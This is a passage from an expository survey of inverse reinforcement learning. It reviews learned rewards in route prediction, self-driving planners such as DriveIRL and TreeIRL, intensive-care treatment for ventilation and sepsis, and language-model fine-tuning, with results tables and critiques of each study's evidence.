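| Separate rewards plus a neural network | 50.3% |

The choice of learning algorithm made much less difference. With the reward model in the last row, maximum entropy matched 50.1% of trips.

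Learning a separate reward for every road segment can compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large bonus for it. The bonus corrects the recommended route, but it doesn't reflect the drivers' preferences, and it would no longer make sense if someone corrected the map. Rewards learned in one region also predicted routes less well in others, which may be due to local preferences or local map errors.

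Matching drivers' routes more often also doesn't necessarily mean giving them better routes. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers may have been following its suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, even though they removed many poor trips.

### Scoring possible trajectories

Once the route is fixed, a self-driving car still has to decide how hard to brake and how close to follow. The dynamics are now uncertain because the results of these decisions depend on what other people do. In Arora and Doshi's merging example, the car on the ramp has to anticipate how the driver already on the freeway will respond.

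*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes Motional's first approach, a planner called DriveIRL. Hand-written code generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. An optional safety filter then removes dangerous ones by checking whether the car could follow each trajectory for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard. A neural network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

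The network learns its scores from human driving. If trajectory i has score zᵢ, the model gives it the probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. This formula is called a *softmax*, and it is the maximum entropy rule applied to a short list of trajectories instead of every possible route.

The human's exact path is usually not among the candidate trajectories, so training removes candidates that might be unsafe and then treats the closest remaining one as the human's choice. The first step is needed because a trajectory can be close to the human's path and still hit something. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left it out, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

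Ordinary maximum entropy training would minimise −log P for the human's choice. DriveIRL uses a *focal loss* instead:

−(1 − P)² log P.

The extra factor shifts training toward examples the network gets wrong, which helps because most driving is routine. If the network gives the human's choice a probability of 0.9, the factor reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.001. If the probability is 0.1, the loss falls only from 2.30 to 1.87. The loss on the difficult example is then about 1,800 times the loss on the easy one, compared with 22 times without the factor.

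The focal loss keeps the trajectories in the same order, which is enough for the planner, but the scores no longer measure how strongly people prefer one trajectory to another. Suppose that drivers in identical situations choose the first of two trajectories 70% of the time. Ordinary training would give that trajectory a probability of 70%, while the focal loss would give it about 58%.

The designers also choose the network's input features, and the network learns from recorded human driving how to weigh them. DriveIRL's features include the time until a collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the sharpest change in acceleration. When the time until a collision was left out, 5.5% of simulations had a collision, compared with 0.1% for the full model.

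In its first road test in Las Vegas, DriveIRL without the safety filter drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route by itself. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only when the test rules required it. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles by itself, and the driver took over only when the rules required it.

### TreeIRL: search first, then a learned choice

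Most of DriveIRL's candidates braked or accelerated too much for the situation, and sometimes none was suitable. TreeIRL, by Tomov and colleagues, keeps the scoring network but finds the candidates with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo.

The search plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step it can choose one of five changes in acceleration, which gives 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. It can't try them all, so it builds a tree of the more promising ones over 400 rounds. In each round, the computer

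1. follows the tree from the present moment, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried,
2. adds a new state at the end,
3. estimates that state's value by simulating the rest of the eight seconds with the Intelligent Driver Model,
4. uses the result to update the values of all the actions that led there.

The search takes about 10 milliseconds and passes 100 trajectories to the scorer.

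TreeIRL uses two rewards. Engineers wrote the first, which guides the search and penalises collisions, small gaps, harsh movements and driving well below the speed limit. Tomov and colleagues trained the second on 1,360 hours of expert driving with the softmax and focal loss. The planner uses this learned score to pick the most human-like trajectory from candidates that already score well in the search. Learning the score is a narrower task than inferring everything a driver cares about, and it is close to cloning, because the training task is to pick out the trajectory nearest to the human's.

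The dynamics come partly from a model that predicts the movements of other vehicles. To save time, the search assumes that other vehicles won't react to what the car does. It also controls only speed, because the tests covered following a lane but not changing lanes.

### Results in simulation and in Las Vegas

Tomov and colleagues first ran seven planners in the nuPlan simulator on 7,051 scenes from recorded traffic. They measured each planner's progress relative to that of the human driver in the same scene.

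| Planner | At-fault collisions per run | Departures from the drivable area per run | Progress | Comfort score | Average distance from the human's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.92 | 4.5 m |
| Imitation alone | 0.05 | 0.03 | 92% | 0.97 | 3.9 m |
| Gigaflow, Motional's version | 0.01 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.38 | 8.4 m |
| Tree search alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 96% | 0.98 | 3.8 m |
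| DriveIRL | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.99 | 3.5 m |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 89% | 0.93 | 3.6 m |
| TreeIRL | 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% | 0.98 | 3.8 m |

The Gigaflow row is weak evidence against self-play, because Motional had to rebuild that system without the original code or trained network. The last four planners are hard to tell apart in the table, but they differ more in 134 scenes where another vehicle cuts in sharply. Tree search alone averaged 0.31 collisions per run, DriveIRL 0.34, DriveIRL with the filter 0.16 and TreeIRL 0.19. The filter made DriveIRL safer but less comfortable. With it, DriveIRL had a comfort score of 0.75, compared with 0.87 for TreeIRL.

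The differences were larger on public roads in Las Vegas, where the four planners drove a combined 536 miles. Except in the first row, the figures are miles per event, so higher is better.

| Measure | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Failure to respond to the vehicle ahead | 57.9 | 2.6 | 87.9 | no failures |
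| Failure when another vehicle cut in | no failures | 5.4 | 44.0 | no failures |
| Traffic light failure | 19.3 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 67.1 |
| Driving too slowly | no events | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
| Any discomfort | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Jerky driving | 2.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| Harsh braking, from vehicle data | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Mild uncomfortable braking, from vehicle data | 7.2 | 64.3 | 17.6 | 15.8 |

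TreeIRL did best on most measures. Counting all safety takeovers, it went 12.5 times as far between them as DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe its safety as about two orders of magnitude better, which is true only of its responses to the vehicle ahead. TreeIRL still needed about 15 takeovers in 268 miles, four of them at traffic lights. If a particular kind of failure never occurred over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as one every 90 miles.

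DriveIRL with the filter had no unplanned takeovers in its 6.9-mile test in 2022, but averaged one every 6.8 miles in the later test. At that rate, more than a third of 6.9-mile drives would have none, so the 2022 test was too short to show much about how often takeovers are needed.

Tomov and colleagues credit the search mainly with safety and progress, and the learned score with comfort. The best check is to compare TreeIRL with tree search alone, since they differ mainly in the scorer. Adding the learned scorer made jerky driving almost five times rarer, which fits their explanation. It also more than doubled the distance between safety takeovers. Smoother driving may account for some of that gain, because the safety driver takes over when the car's behaviour seems dangerous, and smooth braking seems safer than late, abrupt braking. When the researchers simulated what would have happened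 without the takeovers, many cases did not end in a collision.

Comparing TreeIRL with DriveIRL suggests that the quality of the candidate trajectories is important. Both use the same kind of scorer, trained on human driving, but DriveIRL without a filter needed a takeover every 1.4 miles. The learned reward helped choose among good trajectories but couldn't make up for a shortage of them.

### Dangers missing from the record

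A record of careful driving contains little information about how bad a crash is. Suppose a driver slows down, which adds two seconds to her trip and lowers her chance of a crash by one in 100,000. If she thinks this is worthwhile, avoiding a crash is worth at least 200,000 seconds to her, or about 56 hours of travel. To calculate even this lower limit, a learner has to know how much slowing down reduces the risk, which it can't estimate from trips that all end safely.

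More recordings don't easily solve the problem. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo found in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that plain cloning couldn't handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They altered some of the recordings so that the car strayed from the expert's path, in some cases into a collision or off the road, and penalized these outcomes during training.

Four years later, another Waymo team combined cloning with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

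(average discounted reward in simulation) + λ × (average log probability of the human's recorded actions),

where λ sets the importance of imitation. They wrote the reward by hand, and it covers only two dangers. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. Everything else about good driving has to come from the human data, which covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco. Where the data are plentiful, both terms guide the policy. In situations the humans never met, only the reward does.

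The researchers used a classifier to find the scenes most likely to end in a collision or near miss. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. A failure means that the car collided or left the road during a ten-second scene.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
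| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation, the approach behind Causal GAIL, but it had no advantage across all scenes combined. It also covered less distance, which may partly explain its safety. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

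Reinforcement learning alone swerved and accelerated abruptly because its reward had no term for either. Lu and colleagues' combined policy drove more like a person, without anyone having to define humanlike driving. TreeIRL is similar in that engineers specify the dangers and recorded human driving supplies the style, but Lu and colleagues' policy copies the style directly instead of inferring a reward for it.

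The other cars in Lu and colleagues' simulator repeated their recorded movements. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 happened because the policy's car had left the human's path and another car, unable to react, drove into it. Better simulated drivers would make such tests more informative, and learned rewards may help to build them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes inverse reinforcement learning as particularly valuable for this because it can produce realistic and varied traffic without hand-written rewards. These drivers would have to choose actions at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the best action, since real drivers make mistakes and a self-driving car has to cope with them.

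## Medicine: rewards learned from hospital records

Hospitals can't test a learned reward the way a car company can, in a simulator and then on the road with a safety driver ready to take over. They may not give a patient the wrong dose to see what happens, and no simulator reliably predicts how a very ill person will respond to treatment. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe models of patients' future states as error-prone and do not use one.

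Hospital records list measurements and treatments but not the clinician's reasons for choosing a treatment. A doctor who lowers a patient's sedative may want to see whether the patient can breathe unaided, or she may be worried about low blood pressure. Many measurements are also missing. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, used records from three sources, two of which lacked about 80% of the values on average.

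Writing down the goal of treatment is hard too, and formal evidence offers limited help. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. Experienced clinicians presumably know things that the guidelines leave out, which makes it attractive to learn a reward from their decisions.

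### Ventilators and sedation

About a third of critically ill patients need a ventilator, a machine that breathes for them. Taking them off too early or leaving them on too long is associated with more deaths. Many of these patients also need sedation, so the doctor has to make connected decisions about ventilation and sedation.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, made one of the first serious attempts to infer the goals behind doctors' treatment decisions. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They selected 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol, using 566 for training and 141 for testing. They excluded patients who spent less than a day on the ventilator or were not successfully discharged from hospital.

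After the gaps were filled, the records had 13 measurements for every ten minutes of each stay. At each step the doctor could have the ventilator on or off and choose one of four levels of propofol, which makes eight actions.

Yu and colleagues took the seven terms of their reward from an earlier system and inferred only the weights. The earlier system's reward was written by hand, based on guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania.

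| Term | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in these | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when oxygen criteria are not met | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient back on | 0.02 |

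Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature expectations, but the learned policy never converged. They blame features that depended on how long a patient stayed and how often doctors inserted or removed the breathing tube. Both vary with the patient's condition, the shortage of beds and the doctor's habits, so the feature totals didn't separate expert care from other care. With ten-minute steps, an undiscounted count of steps reaches 288 after two days on a ventilator and 1,440 after ten, even if the doctors made the best possible decision every time.

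Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method avoids this problem because it compares actions within a state instead of totals over a stay. The method needs long-term values, which Yu and colleagues calculated from the records by *fitted Q-iteration*. In the first round, a set of decision trees learns to predict the immediate reward. In each later round, the trees learn to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as estimated in the previous round. The next state comes from the record, so fitted Q-iteration needs no separate model of the patient. But it has little or no data for estimating the value of actions that doctors rarely or never took in a given state.

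### What agreement with the doctors shows

Yu and colleagues then checked how often the policy for the learned weights chose the same action as the doctors in the test records. They compared that policy with policies for equal weights and for three random sets of weights.

| Weights | Both decisions | Ventilator | Sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
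| Random, first set | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random, second set | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random, third set | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

The 99.7% match is less impressive than it looks because doctors rarely switch a ventilator on or off. The test records contain about 150,000 steps, over 1,000 per admission. If doctors switched the ventilator three times for each patient, a rule that always left it as it was would also match them 99.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

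The learned weights beat equal weights by only 0.4 percentage points, although the two sets are very different. The learned weight for time on the ventilator is twice the equal weight, and the learned penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator is about a seventh of the equal one. The records are therefore weak evidence about which set is closer to the doctors' priorities. They are evidence against some weights, since the random sets did much worse, but most of that gap was on ventilation. On sedation, the third random set was 0.1 points behind the learned weights.

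Yu and colleagues conclude that clinicians pay more attention to stable vital signs than to oxygen criteria. Part of their evidence is that the decision trees relied most on age, heart rate and breathing rate. But the trees also relied most on these three when the reward weights were set equal instead of being inferred from the doctors' decisions.

The weights are hard to read as priorities because the terms differ in scale. Before weighting, a heart rate well within range adds about 1.5 to the reward at every ten-minute step, while taking the patient off the ventilator adds 1 only once. The sign of the term with the largest weight, time on the ventilator, is also unclear. The paper describes this term as a penalty, but the printed formula adds it instead of subtracting it. If that is a misprint, the doctors wanted patients off the ventilator soon, but if the computer used the formula as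 printed, the inferred reward favors keeping them on it.

The learned policy's agreement with doctors on sedation also differed between groups of patients. It was 44.5% when the patient needed the tube only once and passed the breathing trials, which Yu and colleagues count as expert care, and 63.4% when patients needed the tube more than once. Equal weights gave almost the same figures, 44.4% and 62.8%, so the difference probably comes from the patients or their treatment and not, as Yu and colleagues suggest, from experts' rewards being harder to infer. For example, patients who needed the tube again may have spent long periods on a steady dose, which is easy to predict.

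The labels are also doubtful. A patient may need the tube again because the doctor removed it too early, or because the disease got worse after a sound decision. The study shows that a reward with these seven terms can reproduce about half of the doctors' joint decisions, but not what the doctors were trading off or whether a policy based on the weights would be good for patients. In its conclusion, the paper claims better control of vital signs and fewer reinserted tubes than direct reinforcement learning, but it reports no results for either.

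### Sepsis and the choice of indicators

Most later work has been on sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids given into a vein, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Doctors disagree about the right amounts of fluid and vasopressor, and there are many records to learn from.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses records of 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 14.5% died. Every hour, the system chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. Its reward is a weighted sum of changes in the patient's condition, and a Bayesian method infers the weights.

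They tried three pairs of indicators. The first was two organ failure scores. The second was blood pressure and lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. The third was blood oxygen and clotting time, which a separate model had picked out as the best predictors of death.

| Indicators in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Organ failure scores | 14.5% |
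| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Organ failure scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ failure scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | 14.5% |

With the same method and the same patients, estimated mortality ranged from three points lower than the clinicians' to almost three points higher, depending on which indicators Yu and Huang included. Whoever chooses the indicators is therefore setting much of the goal. The reward with all six indicators had higher estimated mortality than the one with four, even though it could match that reward by giving the other two indicators a weight of zero. This can happen because the method infers the clinicians' goals rather than choosing the weights that save the most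 lives.

### Learning from care that went badly

Perera and colleagues object that most methods assume the recorded care was good, or at least the care of patients who survived. Some survivors were treated poorly at some steps, and some patients died despite good treatment. In Smart Imitator, they try to judge each step separately, using records of 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital.

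1. Group similar patient states. Mark a treatment as poor if the patient's organ failure score, lactate and blood pressure then worsened more than was average for the group.
2. Train one policy to copy the poor treatments and another to imitate the rest while avoiding the poor ones. Make a third policy by mixing the two in equal parts.
3. Apply all three to the recorded states of other patients, and train a reward function that scores the good policy highest and the poor one lowest.
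4. Find the best policy for that reward by reinforcement learning.

Perera and colleagues set most of the goal in the first step, using a rule they wrote with clinical experts. A treatment that makes patients briefly worse before they improve could count as poor under this rule. In the third step, the policies choose actions in states that resulted from the real doctors' treatment, so a poor choice never leads to a worse state later.

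The estimated mortality under the final policy was 11.87%, compared with 21.36% for the clinicians and 14.76% for the best competing method, which used a hand-designed reward. In a second test, on 1,601 people with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Singapore, the estimated share with high blood sugar at the end of treatment fell from 73.57% to 58.22%.

The two sepsis systems make opposite recommendations about vasopressors. Yu and Huang's policies use 40% less fluid and about 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians did. Perera and colleagues' policies use more vasopressor than the clinicians did, which the team says agrees with recent trials. Both teams worked from the same hospital's records and estimate that their policies would save lives.

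The method in Islam's dissertation also learns from failures, using records of patients from Christiana Care, the Mayo Clinic and MIMIC-III, half of whom went into septic shock. It weights each decision by its share of the credit for how the patient did, and by how differently doctors acted at the most similar moments in the records of patients who did well and patients who did badly. Similar decisions in similar states get similar shares of the credit. If doctors did the same thing in both groups, the decision gets little weight.

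The method then infers a reward under which the patients who avoided shock score higher than those who didn't. The formula is the one researchers use when they ask people to compare two trips, but here the patients' outcomes determine which patient ranks higher.

Islam scored the methods by how well they predicted recorded decisions. The table gives one of his measures, the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

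| Method | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| One reward for all patients | 0.640 | 0.553 | 0.635 |
| Rewards that change during treatment | 0.645 | 0.614 | 0.935 |
| The new method | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.934 |

Allowing the reward to change during treatment made a large difference in MIMIC-III, which is plausible because a doctor's aims change as a patient gets worse or recovers. It is harder to believe that cloning does no better than guessing. Islam mentions earlier work on MIMIC-III in which cloning beat other methods on this measure, so the clone here may simply be a poor one.

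His definition of shock also mixes outcome and treatment. A patient with the required diagnosis codes counts as having had septic shock if their blood pressure stayed low or if doctors gave any vasopressor. A patient who gets the drug early can therefore be counted as an example of failure even if their blood pressure did not stay low.

### Rewards from survival and from discharge summaries

Designers can reward survival instead of inferring a reward from doctors' choices. One system that Liu and colleagues review chose target blood sugar levels for sepsis patients. It received 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost 100 if not. Another, which chose medicines, gained or lost 15 points in the same way.

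Survival is easy to defend as a goal, but it gives the learner only one number at the end of a long series of decisions. A patient who leaves hospital healthy also earns the same reward as one who leaves with failed kidneys. Designers can add points for intermediate signs of recovery, but they must then weigh these against survival by hand.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derive the reward from discharge summaries, which describe how a patient responded to treatment and recovered. A language model reads each summary and scores the patient's course from 1 to 5. It also rates how much information the summary contains about sepsis treatment, so that irrelevant summaries count for less. They then learn a reward that ranks patients' courses in the same order as the scores. To check the model's scores,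 three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries.

The final data covered 25,370 intensive care stays. Tan and colleagues trained every policy with the same algorithm and changed only the reward, which isolates the reward's effect better than most comparisons do. Policies trained with the reward from the summaries were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same as with rewards based on outcomes. These findings also held in external data.

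The scale itself contains value judgements. A patient who dies quickly, or whose decline might have been prevented, scores 1, and one who dies after a long and largely irreversible illness scores 2. The reward is therefore higher for the slower death, even though some patients would not prefer it.

Each source of a reward rests on a different assumption:

| Source of the reward | What has to be true |
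|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions (Yu and colleagues) | Doctors usually choose well, and the designer has listed what they care about |
| A rule for spotting poor treatment (Perera and colleagues) | The patient's condition soon afterwards shows whether the treatment was good |
| Comparisons of patients who did well and badly (Islam) | Doctors' decisions, rather than differences between the patients, explain the outcomes |
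| Survival | Survival is the whole goal, and the learner can trace it back to earlier decisions |
| Discharge summaries (Tan and colleagues) | The summaries are fair and the language model reads them correctly |

### Explaining decisions and recommending treatment

These studies often don't distinguish between using an inferred reward to explain doctors' decisions and using it to advise them. A hospital may want to know why its doctors keep some patients on ventilators longer than others, or it may want advice on when to take the next patient off. A good explanation of the doctors' behaviour has to include any habit of sedating patients too heavily, which a system that gives advice should leave out.

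*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) aims mainly to explain doctors' decisions. It first estimates from the records what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment, given the patient's history. It then infers how much weight the doctor gives to each predicted outcome, such as a smaller tumour or worse side effects. A doctor can understand and dispute these weights more easily than a number attached to a state. The method works with a fixed record, but its predictions are right only if the record includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. It also assumes that the doctor expected roughly what the model predicts.

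Decisions made under different conditions, such as after a staffing change, can help a researcher choose between weights that fit the original records equally well, as with the driver whose roads were swapped. For the ventilator study, that would mean finding patients for whom the learned weights and the equal weights imply different treatments.

Even a reward that perfectly explained the clinicians' decisions would describe only their side. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, point out that this line of work infers a single objective for the provider and leaves out what patients say they want. A patient may accept a higher risk of needing the tube again so that she can be awake to talk to her family. Her doctor's decisions will reflect this preference only if the doctor asked her and acted on the answer.

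### Why records can't validate a treatment policy

The mortality figures in these studies are estimates because no patient was treated according to any of the policies. Each team had to infer from the records what would have happened if the doctors had acted differently.

Yu and Huang estimate mortality under a new policy using a curve that relates the value of a doctor's action to the patient's chance of dying. To build the curve, they group recorded states and actions by value and calculate the share of patients in each group who died. They then estimate the new policy's average value and read the corresponding mortality off the curve. Patients in the high-value groups die less often, but very ill patients tend to have low values whatever the doctor does. The curve may therefore largely reflect how sick the patients were, which would make it a poor guide to how many deaths a change of treatment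 would prevent.

Another approach, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (probability of that action under the doctors' policy).

If the new policy always chooses one action, a single disagreement with the doctors makes the weight zero. If it agreed with them half the time, independently at each step, it would match a patient's entire treatment over 72 hours of four-hour steps about once in 262,000 cases. Even with 12,305 patients, the chance of finding a match would be only about 5%.

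Perera and colleagues use a version that also counts treatments that match for only part of the time. Their main policy still had an effective sample size of only 860 steps, about 2% of the clinicians' 37,915. Yu and Huang propose an estimator that varies less from sample to sample, but the upper limit on its systematic error grows with the length of the treatment.

Unrecorded information also distorts the evaluation. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical charts, suppose 12 of the 40 gravely ill patients the doctor treated died, as did 3 of the 60 she left untreated, for an overall mortality of 15%. The importance sampling estimate for a policy of treating nobody is based only on the untreated patients, so it is 5%. But if 24 of the gravely ill patients would have died without treatment, the policy's true mortality is 27%. The policy would nearly double the number of deaths,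 while the estimate shows a two-thirds reduction.

Perera and colleagues also check whether patients did best when the doctors' dose was close to the recommended one. For most groups, deaths rose as the gap between the two doses grew. But the same pattern could appear even if the dose had no effect. If doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, any policy that recommends a small dose will seem right, because the patients who received much more were the ones most likely to die. Perera and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the patients into three levels of severity, but the middle level runs from 5 to 15 on the organ failure score and includes very different patients.

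Their estimate would mean 44% fewer deaths from sepsis. Liu and colleagues note that the vast majority of randomised trials in critical care have had negative findings, so an improvement of that size needs much stronger evidence than a calculation from old records.

Testing a policy on another hospital's records, as Tan and colleagues did, can show whether the result depends on one hospital's habits, but it can't rule out that doctors in both hospitals acted on the same unrecorded signs. A hospital could next run the system during routine care without showing doctors its output, which would expose missing data and absurd recommendations at no risk to patients. Finding out whether patients do better with the system requires a trial that randomly assigns treatment with or without it and compares the outcomes.

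None of the learned-reward systems described here has reached that stage. Perera and colleagues call for trials that re-randomize patients at successive decisions, though they describe such trials as costly, complex and ethically difficult. Islam ran a live test of a policy learned from demonstrations, but in a university probability course, where the policy decided when to overrule students' choices about how to work through a problem.

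## Language models: rewards learned from written examples

Written text is an unusually convenient record to learn from. People have left vast numbers of good answers, summaries and translations, and a language model can answer the same question a thousand times, whereas a hospital can't replay a patient's stay with a different dose. A writer's policy would give the probability of every word she might choose after any possible beginning. Nobody has that policy, and most of the writers aren't available to answer questions.

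### An answer as a trajectory

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe text generation as a sequence of states and actions. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. If the answer so far is "The colour of the sky is" and the model generates "blue", the next state is the question plus "The colour of the sky is blue". The trajectory ends when the model generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. Under this description, *supervised fine-tuning*, the usual way to train a language model on example answers, is behavioural cloning.

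The dynamics are known exactly because each token is added to the end of the text. A learner can therefore generate as many of its own attempts as needed, but it has no access to the writer's judgment of them. A long conversation is harder because the other person's next message is also part of the dynamics.

Training on its own attempts helps a language model less than it helps a driving model, however. A drifting car can steer back, but a language model can't delete a wrong word it has written. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason such training added little to the model's accuracy. They suggest giving models a way to recover, as one earlier method did with a special token for going back and changing a word.

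### One method, step by step

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for a reward under which the best model would be as likely as possible to write the human answers. "Best" includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. For a reward r, the best model writes answer y with a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β),

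where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the maximum entropy rule for routes, except that it starts from the pre-trained model's habits instead of treating all answers alike. The method has four steps.

1. Take a batch of questions with human answers, and have the current model write its own answer to each.
2. Adjust the reward model so that the human answers score higher and the model's own answers score lower.
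3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, with the penalty for moving away from the starting model.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

The adjustment in step 2 has the same form as the one for the driver's weights, which subtracted the predicted minutes and tolls from the recorded ones. Step 2 stops adjusting the reward when no change to it would separate the human answers from the model's on average.

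Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with equal probability, and the demonstrations contain only the third. Fine-tuning to convergence would raise the third answer's probability to 1. If the reward has to lie between 0 and 2β, the method of Li and colleagues raises it to 79% and leaves the other two with about 11% each. They count this as an advantage, because a pre-trained model presumably contains useful information about answers missing from the demonstrations. But the other two answers keep some probability only because the reward is bounded. Without a bound, the third answer's probability would approach 1 here too.

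In practice, Li and colleagues went through the loop only once, because training two models together takes a lot of computing power. They started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on 160,000 replies from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then took the 10,000 replies that a separate reward model scored highest and used them to compare further fine-tuning with reward learning. Reward learning scored higher, but the scores came from the same reward model used to select the training data.

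Another of their tests is more persuasive. The dataset pairs each reply that people preferred with one they rejected, and none of the methods used the rejected replies in training. After training, the fine-tuned model gave the rejected replies a higher probability than the preferred ones, while the models trained through a reward did the opposite.

### Rewards without a reward model

Li and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute because it has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the human answer and lowers the probability of the model's own answer, both relative to the starting model. Across six standard tests, the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 59.5% to 61.0%, and that of the smaller model rose from 37.3% to 37.7%.

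Swamy and colleagues prove that in the simplest form of these methods, lowering the probability of the model's own answers has no effect on average. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering each one as often as the model writes it cancels out, leaving only ordinary fine-tuning. The proof doesn't cover the version that Li and colleagues tested, which passes the difference through a curved function and reuses answers that the model wrote earlier in training. But then the improvement has to come from those details or from the additional training, rather than from a learned goal.

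Wulfmeier and colleagues instead add a term to the fine-tuning loss. For each recorded token a in state s, with s′ as the text after adding it, the loss is

−log π(a | s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

The first part is the ordinary log loss. V is the long-term value of the text so far, calculated from the model's scores for the possible next tokens. The expression in brackets is, up to a scale factor, the reward that the model's probabilities imply for choosing this token. Penalising its square links each choice to the value of what can follow. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs only the record, with no generated answers or second network.

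They tested the method on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using summaries, school mathematics problems and translations. Accuracy improved slightly. The clearer gain was more varied answers, which may help later training stages that compare several answers to the same question. The method also worked better with little data. On the smallest sets of news summaries, fine-tuned models got worse as training went on, while models with the extra term did not.

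Wulfmeier and colleagues then tested whether the implied rewards were correlated with quality, using a version trained partly on the model's own attempts. The rank correlation with a word-overlap score was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, and the correlation with equivalent scores for translations was 0.43. For mathematics, the correlation with correct answers was only 0.17. Without the extra term, all of these correlations were close to zero. The reward therefore reflected something about what makes a summary good, but a model trained hard to maximise the mathematics reward could easily become better at something other than mathematics.

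### Reasoning that the record leaves out

Finished answers usually omit the thinking behind them. Someone who is asked to make 24 from the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6 might write 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and leave out a page of failed attempts. Fine-tuning a model on that expression gives it no examples of the search. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the expression through countless chains of thought, and calculating the answer's probability would require summing over all of them.

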